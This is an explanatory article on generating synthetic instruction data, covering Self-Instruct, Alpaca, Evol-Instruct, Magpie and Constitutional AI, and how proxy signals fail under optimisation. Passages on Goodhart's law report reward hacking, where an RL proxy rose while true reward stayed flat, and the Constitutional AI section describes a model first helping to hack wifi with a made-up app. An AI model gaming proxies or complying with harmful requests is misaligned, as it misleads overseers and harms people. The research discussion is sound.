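# Proxy signals in synthetic instruction data: Alpaca-style, Evol-Instruct-style and self-critique generation

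## How language models are used to write training instructions

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of general text, a stage called pretraining. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a large pretrained model completes a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006 with George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. To turn such a model into an assistant, developers train it further on pairs of instructions and good answers.

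People once wrote most of these pairs, but language models now write many of them, producing what is usually called synthetic instruction data. Lambert judges that synthetic generation "has largely won" for this kind of data, because strong models write better answers in bulk than most people can, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. The datasets have grown accordingly. Alpaca, an early synthetic dataset from 2023, had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, while OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, has about 10 billion tokens. That is too much for people to read, so developers use automatic measurements to choose what to include.

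### Supervised fine-tuning

The training method is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers to given instructions. Write $x$ for the instruction, $y = (y_1, \ldots, y_T)$ for the tokens of the answer, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the next answer token after the instruction and the answer so far. The loss on one such pair is then, as in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026),

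$$\ell_\theta(x, y) = -\log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) - \cdots - \log \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T}),$$

the negative log-probability of the answer. Training makes the average of this loss over the dataset as small as it can. Take an answer of two tokens to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25. The loss is 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08. If training lifts both probabilities to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.21.

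*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) splits the log-probability of the whole text into a part for the instruction and a part for the answer, and sets the instruction's part to zero. The model is therefore not trained to write instructions, but the instructions still matter because they determine the situations in which it is trained to answer.

The formula has no term for whether an answer is correct, so the model is trained to reproduce the wrong answers in the data as well as the right ones. A token to which the model already assigns a probability near 1 adds almost nothing to the loss and hardly changes the parameters. How much an example teaches therefore depends on the model being trained, which causes most of the difficulty in choosing data in advance.

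The teacher is the model that writes the instructions, the answers or both, and the student is the model that trains on them. Often the teacher is a stronger commercial model, and the developer sees its text but not its probabilities. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Large Language Models* that the student then learns through ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's text. One model can also be both teacher and student. In *SELF-INSTRUCT*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write the data on which they then trained GPT-3. They started with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, and the instructions in such a starting set are called seed instructions.

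### A pipeline in four steps

Pipelines vary considerably in detail, but most generate instructions and then responses to them, filter the results, and train a model on what is left.

To get proposals, the developer typically puts a few existing instructions into a prompt and asks the teacher for new ones. The developer also chooses how to word that request. *DS²-Instruct* (2026) uses a template with slots for a keyword, or a pair of keywords, and a "cognitive level", to spread the instructions over topics and kinds of thinking. *FineInstructions* (2026) starts from queries that users wrote. A pipeline may then compare each proposal with the instructions already in its pool. Wang and colleagues admitted a new instruction only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing one was below 0.7. ROUGE-L measures similarity in wording on a scale from 0 to 1, based on the longest sequence of words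 that two texts share in the same order.

The teacher model then answers the instructions. If it generates several answers to one instruction, a selection rule must choose which to use for training the student model. *DS²-Instruct* takes a majority vote among the teacher's samples, which measures how consistent the teacher's answers are. For arithmetic or factual questions, consistency is decent evidence that an answer is correct, though a teacher can also produce the same wrong answer repeatedly.

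Filtering determines which pairs are kept. *DS²-Instruct* uses the same votes for this, dropping an instruction when the votes for its leading answer fall below a threshold. This removes garbled questions, but it can also remove sound questions that are hard for the teacher, since both produce scattered votes. *FineInstructions* uses an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares outputs, to rate the pairs and keeps a high-quality subset. For *Mimir* (2026), a model with fewer than two billion parameters whose training data include Danish, a single larger model generates each example and audits it in a separate call. Van Duijn and colleagues list other common filters: removal of near-duplicates in meaning, removal of text that a reference model finds very improbable, format checks, and scores from a reward model, a model trained to predict human preference as a number.

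The next step is training, in which the developer must decide how many passes to make over the data, how fast the parameters should change and which version of the student to keep. Lambert notes that teams often try several learning rates and choose the version that does best on held-out tests. The developer doesn't have to consider the student's performance until this step, and can complete the first three steps before deciding which student the data are for.

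### Training utility and its stand-ins

What the developer wants to know at every one of these steps is how much the data will improve the student. Call this the training utility of a dataset $D$:

$$U(D) = S(\theta_D) - S(\theta_0),$$

where $S$ is the score on the tasks that matter, $\theta_0$ the student before training and $\theta_D$ the same student after training on $D$.

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-3 on unseen tasks from the Super-NaturalInstructions benchmark. It scored 6.8 before training on its own generated data and 39.9 afterwards, a utility of 33.1 points. For a GPT-3 that also trained on the benchmark's own training tasks, the generated data raised the score from 49.5 to 51.6, a utility of 2.1 points. Much of the larger gain probably came from learning to answer at all, since the original model mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop. A dataset's utility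 therefore depends on the student model and the test.

Measuring the trained student's performance is the most direct check on synthetic data, van Duijn and colleagues point out, but it takes a full training run, and another after each change to the generator or the selection. To learn what each of 50,000 examples contributes, a developer would have to leave each one out in turn and train 50,000 more students. Data influence, the change in the student's loss on a held-out reference set caused by training on one example, is an attempt to estimate this with less compute. Test scores are also noisy. Lambert reports that for the Olmo 3 models most tests of this kind had a standard deviation between 0.25 and 1.5 points with the evaluation setup unchanged. At the upper end, the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so a two-point lead for one dataset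 over another may be due to chance.

Pipelines therefore use proxy signals, measurable stand-ins for utility, to select which data to generate or keep. Word overlap is quick to compute, and a difficulty rating or a judge's score takes one call to a model. Unlike utility, these signals are available for each example before training begins. But they are, in the words of van Duijn and colleagues, "only proxies for usefulness". A dataset can do well on diversity and correctness checks and still fail to improve the student, or make it worse.

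### Three ways a proxy fails

The simplest failure is that the proxy is unrelated to utility. For example, a pool of instructions can score as diverse on a measure of wording even if they all call for the same reasoning. *Better Call Reward* (2026) measured such a case in reinforcement learning (training by reward), not in data selection. The proxy rewarded surface features of legal writing, including citations and legalese. Over roughly 15,000 reward calls, the smoothed proxy rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed flat near zero and the rolling correlation between the two stayed around zero. The paper treats the run as an instance of Goodhart's law, but it seems closer to the simpler failure, because pursuing the proxy apparently did not improve correctness at any point in training.

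Strictly, Goodhart's law applies to a proxy that tracks the goal until someone optimizes for it. Goodhart originally wrote that statistical regularities tend to collapse under pressure for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

If an example's score is its utility plus an error, both measured from their averages, and the two are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, then examples that score $s$ have an average utility of $s/2$. The rest of the score is error. Filtering by score still helps, but it raises average utility only half as much as it raises the average score. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, one of four that *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists. The problem is worse if the errors have a longer tail than utility does, for example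 because a judge occasionally gives a confident, well-formatted answer far too high a score. As the threshold rises, more of the remaining examples are selected because of error, and in the limit their average utility falls back to that of the unfiltered pool. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) gives the same intuition for training itself, where optimizing a proxy objective hard enough leads to a selection dominated by models with a large discrepancy between proxy and goal.

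In a data pipeline, optimisation pressure comes from setting strict thresholds, generating many candidates and keeping a few, and rewriting a text until its score goes up. A judge that works well for discarding the worst tenth of a dataset may work badly for picking the best hundredth. Lambert distinguishes this over-optimisation from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on fresh examples of the same task. An over-optimised model really has improved at the proxy, but the proxy was the wrong thing to improve. Fresh examples will not expose the problem if the same proxy scores them. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), high proxy scores go with real quality early in training, but superficial features dominate the score later.

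A proxy can also rank every candidate correctly and still leave the developer with poor data, because it can only rank candidates that the teacher has generated. Suppose the teacher never writes an instruction that rests on a false premise. The student then gets no practice at objecting to one, and even a perfect filter can't help, because filters only remove examples. This is a problem of coverage, the share of relevant kinds of task, and of the student's kinds of failure, that the data contain. Van Duijn and colleagues report that teachers have such blind spots. Rare cases also appear less often in teachers' output than in human text. To notice these gaps, a developer has to compare the generated pool with something outside it. The *Mimir* developers used the student for this. For part of their data, they looked at the failures of intermediate versions during training, identified the task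 families involved, and generated examples for those.

### What the common tests measure

Any statement about utility depends on the test behind $S$, and two sorts of test recur in this literature.

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how well a model handles open-ended requests. An LLM judge compares the model's answer with a reference model's answer to the same prompt, and the score reflects how often the judge prefers the model's answer. Developers adopted such tests as a cheap replacement for human raters, using models such as GPT-4 as the judge.

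GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics problems, each with a known final answer. A program extracts the answer from the student model's text and checks for a match, so the score doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. The check can still fail because of formatting, and scores near 100% no longer distinguish good models from better ones.

A score from AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard is also a proxy for what users would prefer or benefit from. If one LLM judge filters the training data and another grades the student, a weakness that both share, such as a bias towards long answers, will look like progress. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that students that imitate a teacher can match its style while lagging on facts, and that usually only targeted tests of capability reveal the gap. Tests with checkable answers have a different weakness, because their questions can leak into the training data. Lambert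 recounts that the developers of Tülu 3, an open model, found overlap between Evol-CodeAlpaca, a synthetic training set, and HumanEval, a programming test. A teacher that has memorised test questions can reproduce them in the training data without anyone intending it, and the student's higher score then partly reflects recall.

### Three positions

Researchers disagree about how far to trust the proxies. Some consider variety and difficulty good enough guides. They expect a student model to improve if a capable teacher model is asked for new, hard instructions and the obvious failures are discarded. Others think critique and chain of thought (written intermediate reasoning) are also needed, with the model planning its instructions, checking its own output, and revising or discarding what falls short. A third group thinks what the teacher writes next should be based on the student's own errors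 and gains.

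## The case for generating varied and difficult instructions

Researchers who trust variety and difficulty as guides start from the complaint that people write too few instructions and cover too few kinds of task. Wang and colleagues observed that people writing instructions for datasets mostly produce tasks that are already popular in language research. Hard instructions are even scarcer. The developers of WizardLM, a model from 2023, suggested that this is because few annotators are experts and writing difficult tasks is tiring.

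A developer can ask a language model for a new task thousands of times an hour. On this view, the developer needs only simple rules that reject instructions too close to existing ones and make the rest harder. A student model can learn to follow instructions in general even though some of the example answers will be wrong, and nobody has to work out in advance which examples it needs.

The best-known evidence for generating varied and difficult instructions dates from 2022 to 2024 and concerns student models far weaker than current models. That evidence is now out of date, but developers still use the methods.

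### Self-Instruct

Wang and colleagues started from their 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example. For every prompt, they drew six seed instructions and two that GPT-3 had generated earlier, and had GPT-3 write similar new ones. They included the generated instructions to promote variety.

GPT-3 then sorted the new instructions into classification tasks, which have a small set of possible answers, and everything else. For most tasks, it wrote an input, if the task needed one, and then the output. This order worked badly for classification. When GPT-3 generated examples for detecting grammatical errors, for instance, it usually wrote grammatical sentences. Wang and colleagues therefore reversed the order for classification tasks, so that GPT-3 first listed the possible labels and then wrote an input for each one.

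The novelty filter rejects instructions that score 0.7 or more on ROUGE-L against anything in the pool. Suppose two texts have $m$ and $n$ words and share a series of at most $L$ words in order, with gaps allowed. The usual form of ROUGE-L is the harmonic mean of $L/m$ and $L/n$, which simplifies to

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}.$$

The filter measures wording, so it can block a real change of task and let a paraphrase through. "Write a short poem about the sea" and "Write a short story about the sea" each have seven words and share six in order, so the score is 12/14 = 0.86. If the first is in the pool, the filter rejects the second. "Compose a few rhyming lines on the ocean" has eight words and shares only "a" and "the" with the first instruction, so the score is 4/15 = 0.27. The filter admits it, although it asks for nearly the same thing as the first.

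Self-Instruct keeps a new instruction only if its highest ROUGE-L score against the pool is below a threshold. It collects as many of these instructions as the developer wants, without maximising novelty. A few other rules remove instructions that mention images or graphs, instructions of extreme length, outputs that merely repeat the input, and identical inputs with conflicting outputs.

Wang and colleagues ended up with 52,445 instructions and 82,439 worked examples. They trained GPT-3 on these for two passes, varying the prompt layout so that it would not depend on one format.

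This GPT-3 scored 39.9 on Super-NaturalInstructions. An early InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on private user data and human annotations, scored 40.8, and a GPT-3 trained on an existing public collection of instructions scored 37.9. Wang and colleagues then wrote 252 new instructions of the sort that users might give, on subjects such as email, social media and programming, and the people who wrote the instructions graded the answers on four levels. Counting answers with minor flaws as acceptable, their model came within 5 percentage points of the same InstructGPT.

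They also audited the data. One of them checked 200 randomly chosen instructions, with one worked example each:

| Question | Yes |
|---|---|
| Does the instruction describe a valid task? | 92% |
| Is the input appropriate? | 79% |
| Is the output correct and acceptable? | 58% |
| Are all three valid? | 54% |

With 200 examples, the last figure has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Nearly half the examples had a fault somewhere, yet the student still improved greatly, which is probably the best single fact in favour of the position. Wang and colleagues noted that most of the faulty examples were at least partly correct or in the right format, which may be enough for a model that has not yet learned how to answer.

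Two of their other experiments give less support for using novelty as a guide. When they trained on subsets of different sizes, performance on the 252 instructions almost levelled off after 16,000 generated instructions, and on Super-NaturalInstructions after a few hundred. The remaining tens of thousands had passed the same novelty test but added little. In the second experiment, they kept every instruction and had a stronger InstructGPT model rewrite the outputs. The student trained on the new outputs did 10% better, a larger gain than more instructions produced by that point.

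### Alpaca

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), from Stanford, kept the 175 seeds but changed the teacher to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that already followed instructions well. The student was the seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA. According to *stanford alpaca*, the notes in the project's code repository, the team also wrote a new prompt that spelled out the requirements for an instruction, asked for 20 instructions at a time, stopped treating classification tasks separately, and generated one worked example per instruction. These changes made generation much cheaper, but the criterion for accepting an instruction was still the novelty of its wording.

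The 52,000 examples cost less than $500. Training took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100. These low costs made an instruction-following model affordable for a university group for the first time, or close to it.

In a blind comparison, five student authors judged answers from Alpaca and its teacher, text-davinci-003, on user-oriented instructions written by Wang and colleagues. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. This is striking for such a small model, but with 179 comparisons the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way. Taori and colleagues also described the evaluation as limited in scale and diversity.

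Alpaca's developers acknowledged that it produced toxic text and stereotypes, and that it made up facts more readily than its teacher. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which stopped being true in 1974. Its answers were short because the teacher's answers were short. The novelty filter could not have caught any of these traits because it checks only the wording of instructions. One question the developers left open was which properties of instruction data a developer needs.

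### Evol-Instruct

Alpaca's instructions were numerous and cheap, but mostly easy. *WizardLM* (2023), by researchers from Microsoft and Peking University, used them as the starting point for a new method called Evol-Instruct. It prompts a language model to rewrite an instruction so that it is "a bit harder" for systems such as ChatGPT, but people can still understand and answer it.

Five of the six prompts make an instruction more complex. The first adds a constraint or requirement. The second, which the developers call deepening, widens or deepens the question. The third replaces general concepts with specific ones, the fourth adds an explicit request for several steps of reasoning, and the fifth adds structured input such as a table, code or XML data. Most of these rewrites may add only 10 to 20 words, because the developers feared that a sudden jump to extremely complex instructions would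 harm the student's ability to generalise. The sixth prompt adds breadth by having the model write an entirely new instruction in the same domain, of similar length and difficulty but on a rarer subject.

In each round the pipeline picks one of the six prompts at random for every instruction. ChatGPT rewrites the instruction and then answers it. A rewrite counts as a failure in any of four cases:

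- ChatGPT judges the old and new instructions equal in their requirements and in the depth and breadth of the question.
- The answer contains "sorry" and runs to fewer than 80 words, which the developers took as a sign that ChatGPT had struggled.
- The answer consists only of punctuation and very common words.
- The new instruction contains phrases copied from the rewriting prompt, such as "rewritten prompt".

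After a failure, the old instruction goes back into the pool for another attempt in the next round. Four rounds on Alpaca's 52,000 instructions took about 624,000 calls to ChatGPT and produced 250,000 instructions.

Evol-Instruct prompts for harder instructions but does not optimise a difficulty score. It keeps a new instruction if ChatGPT judges it different from the old one and the text passes three other checks. ChatGPT did rate difficulty from 1 to 10, but the developers used these ratings afterwards to describe the data. The second of the four checks also limits how hard the data can get, because it discards instructions for which the teacher apologises, though it lets confident wrong answers through.

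### One instruction over three rounds

*Tag-Evol* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied Evol-Instruct to a plain programming task, "Reverse the string given in the input", using a large open model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as the rewriter. The table lists the individual changes made over three rounds of rewriting. The last column is a judgement about what new ability each change would require of a student model.

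| Round | Change to the instruction | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain the steps of the algorithm and its time complexity | A skill: analysing an algorithm |
| 2 | The string consists of letters and digits | A condition |
| 2 | The algorithm is recursive | A skill: writing a function that calls itself |
| 2 | State the complexity in Big O notation, the standard notation for how running time grows | A condition on the form of the analysis |
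| 3 | The string is hexadecimal | A condition, which leaves the reversal unchanged |
| 3 | Consider how the length of the string affects performance | Very little, since the Big O analysis already covers it |

The first round turns a one-line exercise into a question about algorithms, and the second adds recursion. By the third round the instruction is longer and looks more technical, but a student that could answer the second version could answer the third too.

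This is a single example, but a larger sample shows a similar result. Wang, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o label 50 instructions with the topics and skills they involve and used the average number of labels as a measure of difficulty. The average was 2.12 for the original instructions and 2.38, 2.30 and 2.44 after one, two and three rounds of Evol-Instruct, so most of the increase came in the first round.

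### How WizardLM performed

The developers compared WizardLM with Vicuna, which was trained on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. To match that number, they trained LLaMA 7B on 70,000 instructions chosen at random from their 250,000. They also compared WizardLM with Alpaca, after replacing Alpaca's original training answers with ones from ChatGPT so that a better teacher model would not explain any difference.

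WizardLM's developers collected 218 test instructions from online projects, platforms and forums, covering 29 skills and a fairly even range of difficulty. Ten annotators ranked the answers of four models without knowing which model wrote each one. WizardLM's win rate was 12.4 points higher than Vicuna's on this test and 3.8 points higher on Vicuna's own test of 80 instructions. Because people had written the instructions in Vicuna's training data, the developers concluded that their machine-written instructions were better.

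WizardLM won 28.0% of comparisons against ChatGPT and lost 40.8%. On instructions rated 8 or above for difficulty, the annotators preferred WizardLM in 42.9% of comparisons and ChatGPT in 35.0%. The developers took this as evidence that training on complex instructions prepares a model for complex requests.

But when GPT-4 graded the same models, it placed ChatGPT ahead on the hard instructions. The developers attributed the disagreement mainly to the annotators' preference for tidy formatting, and to the extra credit they gave for working code and mathematics when answers were otherwise comparable. If formatting explains much of the human preference, WizardLM's lead on hard instructions is weak evidence of greater ability. That lead also rests on only a fraction of the 218 instructions. GPT-4's scores put WizardLM at 78% of ChatGPT's level on average and above 90% on 17 of the 29 skills,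 with clear gaps in code, mathematics and reasoning, where one would most expect harder training instructions to help.

The comparison with Vicuna is better evidence, because the two student models share a base model and had similar amounts of training data. It supports the modest claim that, in 2023, rewriting easy instructions to be harder gave better training data than a similar amount of ordinary user conversations.

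### Revising the rewriting rules

People wrote the rules in Evol-Instruct's prompts and had to devise new ones for each domain. Asking for lower time complexity, for example, makes a programming task harder but doesn't apply to a conversation about gardening. *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Auto Evol-Instruct, in which a model writes the rules instead. The method starts with a general prompt that tells a model to list ways to make the given instruction harder, plan a combination of them, carry out the plan and check the result for anything unreasonable.

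A second model then improves this prompt. It reads a batch of instructions as they change over several rounds, identifies problems such as a rewrite that is no more complex than the original, and proposes a revised prompt. It does this several times in parallel, and the pipeline keeps the revised prompt with the fewest failures on a development set. Zeng and colleagues used about 2,000 instructions to develop the prompt before applying it to the full dataset.

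They state the goal as finding the rewriting method $e$ that maximises $Q(X_e)$, the performance of a student trained on the rewritten data $X_e$. This is training utility in all but name. Because it is too expensive to measure for every candidate prompt, they minimise something else at each step:

$$\lambda(e) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{r \in R_e} F(r).$$

Here $D$ is the development set and $R_e$ contains the teacher's answers to its rewritten instructions. $F(r)$ is 1 if an answer matches one of the failure patterns and 0 otherwise. An answer that opens with "Thank you" and ends with a question mark suggests that the rewriter responded to the instruction instead of making it harder. "Please provide" in an answer suggests that the rewrite lost some necessary information. If 8 out of 100 answers match a pattern, $\lambda$ is 0.08. Auto Evol-Instruct therefore optimises the rate of visibly broken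 rewrites.

Lowering this rate seems to have helped. A student built on Mistral-7B scored 56.9 on GSM8K when trained on the original problems, 63.2 with Evol-Instruct data and 70.7 with Auto Evol-Instruct data. A 13-billion-parameter code model scored 57.9, 61.6 and 65.9 on HumanEval in the corresponding conditions, though the last gain is only seven of the test's 164 problems. On AlpacaEval, however, the Mistral student scored higher with Evol-Instruct (86.7) than with Auto Evol-Instruct (84.4).

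GSM8K scores rose at first as the second model revised the prompt, then fell rapidly after 12 steps. Zeng and colleagues suspected that superfluous material had accumulated in the prompt. The decline resembles over-optimisation of a proxy, because the procedure kept selecting for few failures while the student got worse.

Zeng and colleagues also offer the most direct evidence that variety and difficulty go with better results. For mathematics, chat and code, they had a model label the topics and intentions of 100 instructions from the original data and 100 from the output of each of the two rewriting methods. In all three domains, datasets with more labels per instruction and more distinct labels produced better students. For mathematics, the average number of labels per instruction was 4.82, 4.90 and 5.54, and the corresponding GSM8K scores were 56.9, 61.4 and 64.4. Three datasets per domain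 are too few to separate the effects of variety and difficulty from those of other changes, including the number of broken instructions. Whether label counts predict what a student learns is a separate question.

### Setting difficulty with tags

*Tag-Evol* addresses the repetitiveness of the string example. Evol-Instruct applies the same few strategies to every instruction, and each round builds on the last, so errors can accumulate. Wang, Zhou and colleagues first had a model describe the seed data with specific tags, such as "conditions on variables" or "basic math calculations". To rewrite an instruction, they gave the model a batch of these tags and a budget $b$. The model chose $b$ suitable tags, planned how to work them in, rewrote the instruction and checked the result. They used budgets of 1, 3 and 5 tags for mathematics and 3, 5 and 7 for code, and always started from the original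 instruction.

The number of added tags is exact, since the developer fixes it in advance. With five tags, the string task requires the student to convert letters to character codes, double the digits, locate the third character of the modified string and append its position to the reversed string. This involves more operations than the Evol-Instruct version, but few users would set such a task.

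Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained three base models on the original instructions and on the output of each method. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote all the answers, so differences in the teacher's ability do not affect the comparison. However, the rewritten datasets were three times as large as the original. The table gives average scores over tests of conversation, instruction following, mathematics and code.

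| Student | Original instructions | Evol-Instruct | Auto Evol-Instruct | Tag-Evol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33.9 | 40.0 | 41.4 | 43.7 |
| Llama3-8B | 41.6 | 47.4 | 48.0 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.0 | 59.0 | 60.4 | 61.7 |

Tag-Evol did best for every student. One result in the last row fits the position less well, since plain Evol-Instruct added nothing on average to the strongest student, even with three times the data. Wang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5 may already have learned what it could from the seed data and needed more varied combinations of knowledge. If so, how much the same difficult instructions help depends heavily on the student, and a method that raises difficulty regardless of the student will help less as students improve.

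They also report that Tag-Evol's data scored higher on difficulty and diversity, with 3.28 labels per instruction in the final round against 2.44 for Evol-Instruct. The label count is a partly circular check because Tag-Evol builds its instructions by adding labels, so the students' test scores are better evidence.

### Magpie: sampling without seeds

All the methods so far start from existing instructions, and the new instructions they produce tend to resemble the originals. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) generates instructions without any to start from. A chat model normally receives a marker that opens the user's turn, then the user's text, then markers that end the user's turn and open the model's. Xu and colleagues gave the model only the first marker. Because a language model continues whatever text it receives, it wrote a plausible user request. They then fed this request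 back to the model in the usual way to get an answer.

This works even when the training loss leaves out the instructions, which is slightly surprising. Xu and colleagues hypothesised that models implicitly memorise the distribution of instructions they have seen.

In its raw form, Magpie draws each instruction $x$ with the probability $\pi_\theta(x \mid \text{marker})$ that the model gives it, without optimising anything, so common requests appear often and rare ones seldom. Developers can filter afterwards. Xu and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct rate the quality and difficulty of instructions, scored answers with a reward model, and measured each instruction's distance from its nearest neighbour in a numerical representation of meaning. This distance should catch paraphrases that ROUGE-L misses, such as the two requests for a poem about the sea.

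The method is cheap. Xu and colleagues generated three million examples with Llama-3-8B-Instruct at about $0.12 per thousand, and a million with the 70-billion-parameter version at $1.10 per thousand. They trained the Llama-3-8B base model on 300,000 of these and compared it with the same model trained on other public datasets. The AlpacaEval 2 figures include a correction for answer length.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
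|---|---|---|---|
| Evol-Instruct (143,000 conversations) | 8.5 | 5.1 | 42.9 |
| WildChat, conversations with real users (652,000) | 14.6 | 8.7 | 48.8 |
| OpenHermes 2.5, a mixture of datasets (1 million) | 12.9 | 8.2 | 67.0 |
| Magpie from the 70B teacher, filtered (300,000) | 25.1 | 18.9 | 47.9 |
| Meta's own Llama-3-8B-Instruct (over 10 million) | 22.9 | 20.6 | 71.7 |

On the two tests with an LLM judge, Magpie's data beat every other public supervised fine-tuning dataset that Xu and colleagues tried, and on AlpacaEval 2 it beat Meta's own training. Some of the lead over Evol-Instruct probably comes from the newer teacher's answers. To compare methods with the same teacher, Xu and colleagues also ran Self-Instruct with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The resulting student scored 7.2 on AlpacaEval 2, against 22.0 for one trained on unfiltered Magpie data from the same teacher, although the Magpie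 set was three times as large.

Filtering raised the Arena-Hard score from 15.9 to 18.9 for data from the larger teacher but lowered it from 15.8 to 14.9 for data from the smaller one.

On GSM8K, however, Magpie's student scored well below the one trained on OpenHermes 2.5 and far below Meta's. Xu and colleagues attributed this to the small share of reasoning tasks, since more than half of the instructions sampled from the larger teacher were requests for information. The sampled instructions do vary, but each type appears roughly as often as the teacher predicts users will ask for it. The need for extra data became clear only from the trained student's test scores. To supply it, Xu and colleagues used a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) to tell the teacher it was an assistant for a particular domain. They sampled 150,000 more instructions on mathematics,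 code and reasoning, and the GSM8K score rose to 63.1.

### Later pipelines

Developers have since used these methods on a much larger scale. The CodeFuse and Ling Team at Ant Group used Magpie to generate about 150 million question-answer pairs, or 163 billion tokens, for Ling-Coder-Lite, a code model with 16.8 billion parameters (*Every Sample Matters*, 2025). The team trained the model on these pairs late in pretraining, along with other synthetic data. It sampled the instructions with settings that make unlikely words more frequent, for variety, and the answers with settings that favour likely words, for accuracy.

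The team produced more than 10 million further examples by combining Evol-Instruct with OSS-Instruct, which has a model write programming problems inspired by snippets of real code. A model extracted topics and key points from code and related text, generated five related but distinct variations of each, and wrote problems about them. To cover topics beyond the seeds, the team also had a model write tables of contents for about 200 programming book titles and then problems for each section, which added another 1.2 million. Work on variety has continued in 2026 with pipelines such as DS²-Instruct, which uses keyword templates.

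Ling-Coder-Lite matched other code models of similar size overall and came first on 7 of 12 benchmarks, although these results don't isolate the contribution of the generated instructions. *Every Sample Matters* also describes a check that the earlier methods lacked. The team still generated data for variety and difficulty, but before approving a new dataset, they trained a one-billion-parameter model on an equal mixture of the new and existing data, and trained a control for the same number of tokens on the existing data alone. They accepted the dataset only if the first model did better on coding tests.

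## The case for adding critique and chain of thought

A list of instructions and answers leaves out why the tasks are good. Suppose a seed instruction asks for the fewest coins that make up a given sum. Someone may have chosen it because the obvious method, taking the largest coin first, fails for some sets of coins. Self-Instruct would give the teacher the question without this reason, so the teacher might write another question about coins for which the obvious method works. Similarly, if the answer is only the final number, the student learns nothing about why other numbers are wrong.

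Researchers who favour critique and chain of thought want to put these reasons into the pipeline. They still want varied, hard data generated from seeds, but they expect a model to write better examples if it first works out what a good one requires. Mehri, Chen and colleagues (2025) add in *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback* that developers choose their seeds carefully, so analysing a seed should be more informative than critiquing a model's latest output.

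### What the extra text is for

Discussions often conflate the different points at which reasoning and critique can enter a pipeline. A teacher can reason to plan an instruction before writing it. A model can also criticise an existing example so that the pipeline can revise, rank or discard it. In both cases, the developer usually throws away the reasoning or critique and trains the student on the finished example. Alternatively, the developer can train the student to write the reasoning or critique itself, so that those tokens count towards the training loss.

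| Use of the reasoning or critique | What the student trains on | Proxy signal |
|---|---|---|
| Planning an instruction | The new instruction | The teacher's view of what makes the seeds good |
| Revising or filtering | The examples that result | A critic's verdict, such as a score on a rubric |
| Training target | The reasoning or critique itself | The reputation of the model that wrote it, often without a check on each text |

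Evidence that critique or chain of thought helps in one use is weak evidence that it helps in another. A model may plan good questions and still judge answers badly, and a student model may benefit from critiques that it could not have written.

### Constitutional AI: critique as a way to revise answers

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic wanted to make an assistant less harmful without asking people to label harmful answers. They replaced the labels with 16 short written principles, which they called a constitution. They started with a model they had trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

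One prompt is a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model agrees and recommends a fictitious app. The model then receives an instruction to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it writes that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. After a further instruction to remove the harmful content, the model writes a new answer that advises against the hacking and mentions the legal risk. Finally, the pipeline pairs the original request with the new answer and drops the critique.

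The new pair has the same form as the old one, so the pipeline can repeat the process. Bai and colleagues did this four times for each prompt, each time with a randomly drawn principle. They obtained about 731,000 revised answers from 182,831 prompts, 42,496 of which were written by people. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train a pretrained model on all of these answers and about 271,000 of the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests.

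The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. A reward model trained on human comparisons scored each later revision higher for harmlessness but lower for helpfulness. Crowdworkers found the resulting student both less harmful and less helpful than the helpful-only model.

Bai and colleagues also tested whether the critique was necessary by asking for a revision directly. Critiques made small models' revisions less harmful but made no noticeable difference for large models. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, though the revisions were generally still an improvement. For the larger models, most of the benefit probably came from asking for a rewrite under a stated principle rather than from the critique.

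In a second stage, a model chose the better of two answers under a principle, and a reward model learned from these choices. Chain of thought made larger models considerably better at choosing on 438 test comparisons. It also made them overconfident, because after arguing for one option, a model gave it a probability near 100%. Results improved when Bai and colleagues limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%. But too much training against the reward model still produced assistants that were overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

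### Self-Rewarding Language Models: critique as a score

A critique can also end with a numerical score. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Meta's open model Llama 2 70B score its own answers, then trained it on the results.

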